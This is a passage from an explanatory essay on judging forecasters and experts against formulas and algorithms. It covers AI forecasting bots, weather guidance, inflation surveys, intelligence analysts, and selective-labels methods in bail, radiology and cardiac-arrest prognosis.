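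A model's forecasts can still contain information that the market's do not. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 harder questions. The combined forecasts of the system and the market were more accurate than the market's alone, which could not have happened if the system had only copied the market.

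Some other claims that models beat superforecasters rest on questions that had already resolved, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem and the need for the difficulty adjustment by giving new questions to professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") in the same season. The table shows the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

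| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Only the best bots came close to tying the professionals in the summer results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 and that professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. No record is yet long enough to compare people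 and language models on forecasts several years ahead.

### How the questions shape the result

A tournament can use only questions that will resolve soon enough to be scored. "Will an incident in the South China Sea kill at least one person in 2013?" qualifies, while "Is China becoming more aggressive?" does not, although a government may care more about the second. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set out to study threats to humanity over the rest of the century, but its first 38 resolved questions covered topics such as AI test scores and the price of hydrogen. Its organizers had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views on the larger risks to trust. So far, forecasters' accuracy on them has had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks.

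Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose questions about nuclear proliferation and borders to give forecasters a fair chance, and that skeptics can object that this choice favored the forecasters. Nobody can draw a random sample of questions, because there is no complete list of possible questions to sample from. They propose that optimists and skeptics take turns choosing questions that are hard for the other side.

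Questions that share a cause also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Rapid progress in language models drove all four AI outcomes in the table above, so the superforecasters' four misses were largely one mistake. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 38 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Two groups of forecasters could then differ quite a lot in skill without the difference being detectable in their scores.

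The Brier score also depends on how rare the events are, as it did with Finley's tornadoes. The proliferation specialists' 0.034 looks almost three times as good as the border specialists' 0.097, but borders changed more often than nuclear status did. The skill scores, which adjust for this, were 0.56 and 0.24. IARPA's preference for uncertain questions would have made its forecasters' Brier scores look worse for the same reason.

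Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to score because history happens only once. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the non-specialists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but that outcome can't show whether they were right about the danger or the world was lucky. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how a nuclear war before 2007 would have changed the combined scores for the 10- and 25-year forecasts. With the same knowledge and forecasts, the specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than the non-specialists' 0.73.

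## Working forecasters whose records are kept

Tetlock's political experts made their forecasts for his research, under a promise of anonymity. Weather forecasters, the economists who answer inflation surveys and some intelligence analysts make predictions as part of their normal work, and researchers can score their records. There are very good formulas to compare with weather forecasters and mediocre ones to compare with inflation forecasters, but nobody has written a formula for the questions that intelligence analysts answer.

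### Weather

The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its rain forecasts since 1965. Brier's colleagues had been badly overconfident fifteen years earlier. But Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could state well-calibrated probabilities for rain and temperature.

Forecasters can be well calibrated without adding anything to the computer forecasts they consult, known as guidance. Since the 1970s the main guidance has been model output statistics (MOS), formulas that correct a physics-based weather model using its past errors at each place. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared the Weather Service's forecasts for 30 places from July to early November 2003 with MOS forecasts from four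 models and with the plain average of the four. The table gives the average temperature error in degrees Fahrenheit and the Brier score for rain.

| | Forecasters | Average of four MOS forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 2.35 | 2.29 |
| Daytime high, day 1 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Nighttime low, day 2 | 2.26 | 2.10 |
| Daytime high, day 2 | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| Nighttime low, day 3 | 2.60 | 2.43 |
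| Days with a change of 10°F or more | 3.64 | 3.48 |
| Rain (Brier score) | 0.094 | 0.090 |

On temperature, the forecasters beat each of the four MOS forecasts, the best of which had an error of 2.56, but lost to the average of the four, which takes seconds to compute. The differences are small and the period covers only one warm season. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Baars and Mass, 2005) extended the comparison to a full year at 29 places, and the average of three MOS forecasts matched or beat the forecasters at nearly all of them. Weighting the three by their past accuracy did better still. Relative to MOS, the forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

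Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, studied a national center whose forecasters see nearly all the available models. They scored heavy-rain forecasts with the threat score, which is the number of correctly forecast events divided by the sum of those events, the missed events and the false alarms. (Finley's tornado forecasts would score 28/123, or 0.23.) For first-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain, the forecasters' threat score was 20% to 40% higher than those of two American models and 5% to 15% higher than that of the leading European model. At its rate of improvement, one of the American models would have needed about 13 years to match the forecasters.

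That margin disappeared against a stronger rule, an automatic blend of many models that was corrected for their known biases and available an hour before the forecasters' own product. In 2012 the blend did about as well as the forecasters, even for extreme rain. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a bias-corrected average of European model runs was significantly better than the forecasters.

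Novak's team also scored the forecasters' overrides. Small changes to MOS temperatures reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of 8°F or more were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. These forecasters seem to recognize real exceptions that the model misses, unlike the hiring psychologists, whose shifting weights barely beat random ones. But the test used ordinary MOS, not the best blend, which might have corrected many of the same errors by itself.

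Hurricane forecasts followed a similar course. Franklin (2006), in *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, found that the Center's official track forecasts consistently beat the individual physics-based models and much of the consensus guidance, though the most accurate track guidance was a consensus of models. Since about 2022, forecasters have also had AI weather models, which are trained on decades of past weather and run in seconds. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), AI models beat both the corrected consensus and the Center's official track forecast at nearly every lead time in 2025, but ABC11's *How AI speed and human insight make hurricane forecasts more accurate* names the Center and Google as that season's overall winners.

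ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026) reports that the Center's track errors were below the five-year average at every lead time, but its errors on storm strength were well above normal because many storms intensified quickly. Comparing the Center with the season's best model is slightly unfair, because nobody knew in the spring which model would turn out best.

It is doubtful that human forecasters still improve on the best AI guidance for hurricane tracks, though one season is too short to settle the question. The National Weather Service has published an interview in which the answer to whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters is a "resounding 'no'". The reason given is that somebody must understand the tools' strengths and weaknesses. That may be right, but it isn't evidence about whose forecasts are more accurate.

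Knowing a tool's weaknesses can also mislead forecasters. Before New York's blizzard of February 2026, one long-running American model consistently predicted a huge storm, while newer AI systems gave less certain forecasts. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that many forecasters held back, partly because of that model's past performance and partly because no other model matched its forecast. Discounting a lone model with a poor record is probably sound on average, but it failed in this case.

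### Inflation

Economists have trouble writing a rule that forecasts inflation better than surveys do. *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2006) tested four ways of forecasting US inflation on data that had not been used to make the forecasts: models that extrapolate from past inflation, regressions on economic activity, models that infer expected inflation from interest rates, and surveys of people's expectations. The surveys were the most accurate, and there was little evidence that combining them with the models improved the forecast.

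Two surveys of professionals, the Livingston survey and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, did best, according to a summary from the NBER, the American economic research organization that circulated the paper. The Michigan survey, which questions ordinary households, also beat the models. Households have no formula or special training, so the models must have been missing something widely known.

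Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, ran a larger comparison and again found that judgment beat models, often by a wide margin. They also tested a very simple method that takes only two numbers from the experts, their estimate of inflation in the current quarter and their long-run forecast, and draws a smooth path between them. If the experts put inflation at 4% now and 2% in the long run, the forecasts in between fall gradually from 4% to 2%. This glide path did about as well as the experts' actual forecasts for those quarters.

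Much of the experts' advantage lies in those two numbers. Their advantage in the first comes partly from newer information. Official inflation figures appear weeks after the prices they describe, so an economist who has seen this month's gasoline prices starts closer to the truth than a model that uses only past figures. A test of the Survey of Professional Forecasters against simple statistical rules supports this explanation. The survey had a clear advantage for the current quarter, but beyond it, forecasts of no change, stated as probabilities, did equally well.

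In a 2009 study, Faust and Wright compared the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecasts with models that used only the data available at the time. Most of the staff's lead on economic growth came from knowing the current state of the economy, but their inflation forecasts still beat the best models. Better knowledge of the present therefore explains part of the advantage of judgment, but probably not all of it.

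Some of that knowledge can also go into a rule. Statisticians have built models that estimate current inflation from as few as ten data series, including some updated weekly or daily. This resembles Dawes's recommendation that people choose the facts and a formula combine them.

### Intelligence

Most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). An exception is a Canadian government unit whose analysts for the Middle East and Africa put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts, written by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011. Two outside experts decided whether each event had happened.

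The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their AUC was 0.94. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is the base-rate uncertainty (0.240) plus the calibration error (0.016) minus discrimination (0.182). The skill score relative to the base rate was 0.69. Senior analysts had an AUC of 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909. Tetlock's experts showed no such benefit from experience. Even his best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the analysts' forecasts.

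The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their work to skeptical managers and ministers learn to be cautious.

They then moved each forecast further from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, which cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose and tested the adjustment on the same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Turning a 90% forecast into a certainty is also risky in a briefing about war.

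Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian forecasters could be fairly compared with Tetlock's experts. His experts had done worst on questions that often ran five years or more, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts resolved within a year. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, so most of the questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate the questions' difficulty, but only after the outcomes were known, when a question that came out as expected looks easier. Tetlock and Mellers also note that the best teams in the IARPA tournament reached similar Brier scores over similar periods.

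Mandel and Barnes returned to the question of easy topics in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018). They scored 2,013 forecasts after converting words such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the forecasts were again underconfident. Forecasts that reports highlighted as key judgments scored as well as the rest, which is evidence against the idea that trivial predictions had raised the scores.

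Comparing the analysts with a simple rule, such as always forecasting no change, would measure the difficulty of the questions better than ratings can. If the rule scored nearly as well as the analysts, their 0.074 would be little evidence of skill. The 2014 paper quotes two forecasts, one against a new war and one against a closer alliance, and both are forecasts of no change. But nobody has scored the rule on the whole set, which would require deciding what "no change" means for each question. The base rate is a poor substitute because it depends on wording. An analyst with the same knowledge can forecast that a president will fall, which is a rare event, or that he will survive, which is a common one.

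Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports with forecasts on the same questions from a prediction market open only to intelligence analysts. The reports gave no probabilities, so analysts from a separate group of five read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate than those estimates.

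Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading the reports.

| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own updated forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

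Readers' estimates of what the reports implied scored no better than saying 50% every time. The readers' own forecasts improved after they read the reports, but those updated forecasts also drew on newer information. Their estimates of what a report implied also had a correlation of 0.52 with their own beliefs. Mandel concludes that the study can't establish whether the market beat the reports, because the reports' own forecasts were never on record.

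### The conditions for skilled intuition

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to reliably predict what happens next, and when the person has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence does not indicate whether these conditions hold.

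In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. The first group mostly judges things that stay the same or behave regularly, while the second mostly predicts what people will do.

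Weather fits the conditions best. The atmosphere follows stable laws, and forecasters answer the same question every day and learn the outcome before the next forecast. They are well calibrated, as the conditions would lead us to expect, but they may still not beat a formula, because an environment regular enough for a person to learn from is also regular enough to fit a formula to. Heavy rain shows how forecasters do when they get little practice. For three inches or more, the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters were well ahead of single models on the first day of the forecast but not reliably ahead on the third.

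Inflation forecasting fits Kahneman and Klein's two conditions poorly. Feedback is clear, but a forecast for next year takes a year to resolve, and the link between unemployment and inflation, on which many models rely, has weakened over time. Judgment still beats the models, though by the two conditions it should be weak here. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas a survey average pools many people who can look up prices and run their own models. The households in the Michigan survey have no training and aren't told their scores, but averaging cancels many of their individual errors.

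The Canadian analysts are the hardest case for the theory. Their profession is on Shanteau's list of those with poor expert performance, they predict human behavior, and they had no systematic feedback on their accuracy. Yet their forecasts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't. They consulted colleagues and their managers reviewed the forecasts, so few of the forecasts were one person's intuition. Their questions may also have been easy. Their underconfidence does fit the theory, since people who never see their scores can't learn that they are better than they think.

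### Separating the forecaster from the rule

Forecasters normally see the rule's output before they make their own forecast. In the 2003 comparison, the Weather Service's temperature errors rose and fell with those of the MOS average. Both sets of forecasts were slightly too cool in summer and slightly too warm in autumn, but the Weather Service's bias was a little smaller each time. Baars and colleagues read this as a sign that forecasters rely heavily on MOS and know its biases. At the Weather Prediction Center, the forecasters' yearly threat scores correlated at 0.91 and 0.88 with those of two of the models they used.

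A tie between forecaster and rule can therefore mean that the forecaster would do just as well without the rule, or that she copies it. A small lead can come from real extra knowledge (C in the lens model) or from the few hours of newer observations that forecasters often have. To allow for the newer observations, Novak and colleagues also compared the forecasters with a MOS forecast issued four hours after theirs. The forecasters' lead on temperature shrank from 7–9% to 4–5%.

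The surest way to separate a forecaster's own skill from the contribution of the guidance is to have her record one probability before she sees the guidance and another afterwards. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments in Weather Service offices, including one on how guidance affects rain probabilities. Routine records keep only the final forecast. They can show how accurate a forecaster is with guidance, and whether her changes to it helped, but not how well she would forecast alone.

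## Decisions whose outcomes are only partly seen

A judge deciding on bail predicts whether the defendant would miss his court date or commit a crime if she released him before trial. Her decision also determines whether anyone can check that prediction. If she releases him, the outcome will be on record within months, but if she jails him, nobody will learn what he would have done. Researchers call outcomes that appear only after one of the possible decisions selective labels. Verification bias in diagnosis is a milder version of the problem, because a researcher could in principle biopsy the patients whom a doctor had reassured, whereas no later test can show how a jailed defendant would have behaved on bail.

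### Why released defendants are the wrong test

The obvious way to compare a judge with an algorithm (here, a rule a computer fits to thousands of past cases) is to use the defendants whose outcomes are known. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 50 and jails the other 50, who seemed agitated or had no family in the courtroom. Five of the released defendants miss their court date. An algorithm trained on the released defendants gives everyone with this record a 10% risk. It will look perfectly calibrated when tested on released defendants.

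The data are the same whether 20 or only 5 of the jailed defendants would also have missed court. If 20 would have, the true risk for this record is 25%, and a court that followed the algorithm would release 20 people who would miss court. If 5 would have, the algorithm is right, and the judge jailed 45 people who would have come to court.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalize the problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let X be the recorded facts, Y = 1 the bad outcome and D = 1 the decision that lets the outcome be observed. A court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the risk for anyone with these facts, but a model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk for those with these facts whom a judge released.

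Testing only on released defendants also distorts the judge's score. She made the same decision about all of them, so the test can't measure how well she distinguishes risky defendants from safe ones, and it counts every missed court date as her mistake. It leaves out the defendants she jailed, so she gets no credit for the dangerous ones and no penalty for the harmless ones.

### Strict and lenient judges

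Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so the judges see similar mixes of defendants. Some judges still release many more defendants than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference in a method called contraction. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 defendants per judge.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, plus 100 detentions chosen by the algorithm |
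|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Released and missed court | 180 | 140 | 120 |
| Released and came to court | 720 | 660 | 680 |

Because cases were assigned almost at random, each judge had about the same number of defendants who would miss court if released. The strict judge released 40 fewer of these defendants, so 40 of the 100 extra people she jailed would have missed court and the other 60 would have come. These totals can be worked out even though nobody knows which jailed defendants were in which group.

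The researcher then takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 100 the algorithm ranks as riskiest. In the example, 60 of those 100 had missed court. Jailing the 100 would leave 120 missed court dates, compared with 140 under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

Contraction can only add detentions, because the outcomes of the people the lenient judge jailed are missing. It also tests the algorithm as a supplement to a lenient judge. The 100 people she jailed may include some whose danger was obvious in the courtroom but not from the file, and an algorithm working alone would have had to decide whether to release them too.

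*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City. Its main outcome, which it calls "crime" for short, was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to weigh. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom an algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest. By following the algorithm's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with about half as many additional detentions.

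The paper's best-known figures are larger. In a simulation that ranked all defendants by predicted risk, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Cutting jailing requires releasing people whom judges had jailed, so these figures depend on estimates of how those people would have behaved. The contraction results need no such estimates and also show a gain, so the existence of a gain is much more certain than its size.

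A judge may also have aims that the algorithm's target leaves out, such as preventing violence or treating races equally. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

Economists also use differences between judges to estimate the average risk among all defendants. In the example, 17.5% of the strict judge's released defendants missed court, as did 20% of the lenient judge's. Extending a straight line through these rates to a judge who releases everyone gives 22.5%, or 225 of 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge released 180 of those 225, so about 45 of the 100 people she jailed would have missed court. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, and a curved line would give a different answer.

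### Bounds on the missing outcomes

Researchers can also look for conclusions that hold for every possible value of the missing outcomes, which avoids guessing those values. In 2024 the economist Ashesh Rambachan published a test of this kind for judges who see facts not in the file.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 older defendants, and 90 of them miss court. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 jailed defendants would have missed court, so between 90 and 190 of the 1,000 would miss court if all were released. A strict judge with 1,000 similar older defendants releases 600, of whom 50 miss court, and jails 400. Between 40 and 140 of those 400 would have missed court, which is at most 35%. If 45% of the younger defendants she releases miss court, they are riskier on average than the older defendants she jails. Nothing she noticed in the courtroom can justify that, unless she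 thinks a missed court date matters less when the defendant is young.

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes of this sort. The true share could be much higher, because the test finds only mistakes that no private information could explain.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, similarly test whether another rule would be more accurate than one already in use. Their method assumes that every missing outcome would have proved the existing rule right. If the other rule is still more accurate under that assumption, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

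For example, a rule might recommend jail for all 100 defendants with a certain record. Judges released 80 of them, and 64 came to court. Even if all 20 jailed defendants would have missed court, the rule's recommendation would be right for only 36 people and wrong for 64, so recommending release would be better. If judges had released only 60 and 48 had come to court, the jail recommendation could be right for as many as 52, so the data could not show that recommending release would be better. For a single group of defendants, replacing a jail recommendation with release is a guaranteed improvement only if more than half of the group is known to have come to court.

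The full method requires the new rule to be more accurate for each of two groups, such as two races, without widening the gap between their detention rates. It treats a needless detention and a missed court date as equally bad, which many courts would not accept. It also needs some released defendants of every kind, including both people who appeared in court and people who did not. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data, so it is unclear how often the guarantee would be available in practice.

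### Expert agreement in place of the outcome

Comparing strict and lenient judges works only where they disagree. Defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, as in New Hampshire, so there may be no outcomes to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed filling such gaps with the experts' own prediction. If nearly every expert would make the decision that hides the outcome, the researcher records the outcome the experts evidently expected.

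One study filled in missing outcomes in data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. It used the first report about each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, and it was known only for reports that workers had passed on. Where a model of the workers' decisions gave a report less than a 5% chance of investigation, the study recorded that no removal would have occurred. This barely changed the prediction algorithm's accuracy on the real data, because few reports were that clear. Accuracy improved much more in a simulation, but the simulation assumed that confident workers were right, and that assumption is in doubt.

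De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended the method to outcomes that are known but too narrow. In child welfare, removal is only a proxy outcome, because a child may be in danger even if the family needs help rather than separation. Only one worker had handled each report, so they estimated agreement by checking whether a model's prediction depended on many workers' past decisions or only a few. Workers consistently treated some reports as high-risk when a model trained on removals did not. Adding the workers' agreement made the algorithm much more precise on those reports.

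The method fails when experts share a mistake. If every call worker dismisses reports from wealthy suburbs, nobody investigates those families, no child there is removed, and the algorithm learns that suburban children are safe. The method would also treat the three radiologists who all learned that a ragged edge means cancer as a reliable source of labels. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that observed data alone cannot show whether agreement comes from knowledge or shared bias. They suggest comparing how the model treats different demographic groups, which can raise suspicion of bias but can't confirm it or rule it out.

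### Judges and managers who overrule the algorithm

Where courts and firms already use algorithms, researchers can study the cases in which professionals override them. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges to estimate how accurate the judges' overrides were, including those that led to detention.

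About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less strongly to very striking events, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. This fits the broken-leg problem, in which an expert's real exceptions help only if she makes few false ones. A court can't tell which judges are in the successful 10% without scoring them, and the judges' confidence is unlikely to be a good guide.

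Managers who hire staff seem to choose worse when they overrule a test. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still choose whom they liked. The outcome was how long workers stayed, which could be seen only for applicants who were hired. Hoffman, Kahn and Li therefore compared managers with similar pools of applicants. The hires of managers who passed over greens for yellows left sooner than other managers' hires. If those managers had noticed something valuable in the yellows, their hires should have stayed at least as long. A manager might knowingly accept a shorter stay from a more productive worker, so the result is weaker evidence about the quality of the hires than about how long they stay.

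*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses methods by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues for dealing with what it describes as the core difficulty, that the data come from the same decision system researchers hope to improve. Their trial randomly determined whether a judge would see a risk score. The two sets of cases therefore contained about the same number of people who would reoffend, so subtracting one set's results from the other's gives the difference in the judge's errors, as it does when comparing strict and lenient judges. Seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate.

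That result is compatible with the New York studies, because courts' risk scores are often short checklists, while Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning on a very large set of local cases. But it shows that a large gain in New York is no evidence that a different algorithm would beat the judge in another court.

### A test for what the file omits

Judges and managers can predict less accurately than an algorithm overall and still use relevant information that it lacks. Rohan Alur and colleagues (2023) devised a test for whether an expert uses such information. The researcher finds pairs of cases with the same or nearly the same recorded facts, then swaps the expert's two predictions in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. The researcher repeats this many times. If the expert used no information about the outcome beyond the recorded facts, the swapped predictions will be about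 as accurate as the originals. If accuracy nearly always falls, the expert was using information missing from the recorded facts.

A pair affects the result only if both its predictions and its outcomes differ. Suppose a doctor has 20 such pairs. In each, she admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. She admitted the right patient in 16 pairs. The researcher repeats the random swapping thousands of times and counts how often it does at least as well. It would get 16 or more pairs right about 0.6% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation of her record.

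Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who had to decide whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. The doctors passed, so their decisions contained information that the standard screening score did not use. Yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Both can be true because the test swaps decisions only between patients with similar records. A doctor who gives too little weight to low blood pressure will misjudge patients who differ in blood pressure, but swapping decisions between patients with the same blood pressure won't reveal the error. A hospital in this position would probably do best to combine the doctors' opinions with the score.

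The test can also make doctors appear to know more than they do. Inpatients are monitored more closely and treated more, so if receiving a certain treatment counts as proof that a patient needed admission, admission itself makes that proof more likely. Paired patients who are only nearly identical may also differ slightly in recorded facts that an algorithm could have used.

### Radiologists and the pneumonias they missed

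A radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray creates another kind of selective label. If she diagnoses pneumonia, the patient usually gets antibiotics, and his recovery doesn't show whether he had pneumonia. If she misses pneumonia, he is likely to come back sicker within days. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022) used these return visits to score radiologists in the US veterans' health system. They counted a miss when a patient who wasn't initially diagnosed with pneumonia received that diagnosis within the next ten days.

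Patients reached radiologists almost at random, so radiologists' false alarms can also be compared by subtraction. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays. The first diagnoses 90 patients with pneumonia and misses 5 cases, while the second diagnoses 120 and misses 15. About the same number of patients in each group have pneumonia, so the second radiologist found about 10 fewer true cases despite making 30 more diagnoses. She must therefore have raised about 40 more false alarms. If the two had differed only in how readily they diagnose, the second would have missed fewer cases than the first.

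In the real data, as in this example, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it, so they differed in skill as well as in threshold. In Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates. Radiologists treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, so less skilled ones sensibly diagnose more people. A guideline that made everyone diagnose at the same rate would remove that protection against misses, and in the model, training works better than uniform guidelines.

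Some of the later diagnoses must have been new infections, and some missed cases cleared up unnoticed. Near-random assignment should spread both about evenly across radiologists, so comparing them is much more reliable than relying on any one radiologist's miss rate.

The finding also affects the bail studies. Extending the line from strict and lenient judges to one who releases everyone assumes that judges differ mainly in strictness. The line will have the wrong slope if strict judges are also worse at telling which defendants are risky, just as the radiologists who diagnosed the most cases were worse at telling which patients were ill. Contraction does not need this assumption, because it counts only outcomes that occurred.

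### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors have to predict whether they will wake. If the doctors expect no recovery, they may advise the family to withdraw life support, and the patient's death then makes the prediction come true. Suppose doctors predict that 100 patients will not wake and withdraw treatment from all of them. Even if 20 would have woken, the data will show 100 deaths and a hit rate of 100%. The 20 wrong predictions are counted as correct, whereas wrongly denying bail leaves the outcome missing from the data.

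Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients treated at one American center between 2010 and 2022. For 1,429 of them, the outcome under continued treatment is unknown, either because doctors limited treatment or because another crisis, such as organ failure or a second cardiac arrest, cut the recovery short. The other 1,068 had a usable outcome, and 726 of them regained consciousness and left the hospital alive. Earlier researchers often recorded patients with unknown outcomes as failures to recover, so a model trained on those records mostly learns to predict when doctors limit treatment.

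An earlier clinical study asked experts to read summaries of the 1,429 cases and estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital if treatment had continued. Three to five experts independently rated each patient on a seven-step scale from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues trained models to predict the known outcomes and, to varying degrees, to match the experts' average estimates for the other patients. The table shows three versions of their model.

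| Weight on the experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from the experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three versions rank patients with known outcomes equally well, as measured by AUC. For patients with unknown outcomes, the model trained only on known outcomes predicted chances of recovery that differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average and were generally much higher. The two versions that also used the experts' estimates agreed with them more closely but gave less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes. Predicting the 68% base rate for each of these patients would give a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than either version's. Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the extra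 weight these versions gave to patients known not to have recovered (32 times the normal weight in the strong version), which lowers every prediction.

The gap of 41 points has two possible explanations, and the study can't separate them. The model used only nine facts, such as age, heart rhythm and an early score for coma depth. Doctors may have limited treatment for patients who were worse off in ways not covered by those facts, in which case the experts were right to be more pessimistic than the model. Or the experts may share their profession's pessimism, formed from patients who died after treatment stopped. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a record of expert belief, not as the truth, and let the model's users decide how much weight to give them.

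A pessimistic prognosis can be proved wrong only if doctors continue treatment. Researchers have tested prognostic signs in South Korea and Italy, where doctors have seldom withdrawn life support after cardiac arrest, so patients whose signs indicated no hope of recovery could still wake up. Those results are the strongest evidence on whether the signs are reliable. They are less informative about an American doctor's bedside judgment, which also relies on impressions that no test recorded.

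## Experts who judge which option will do better

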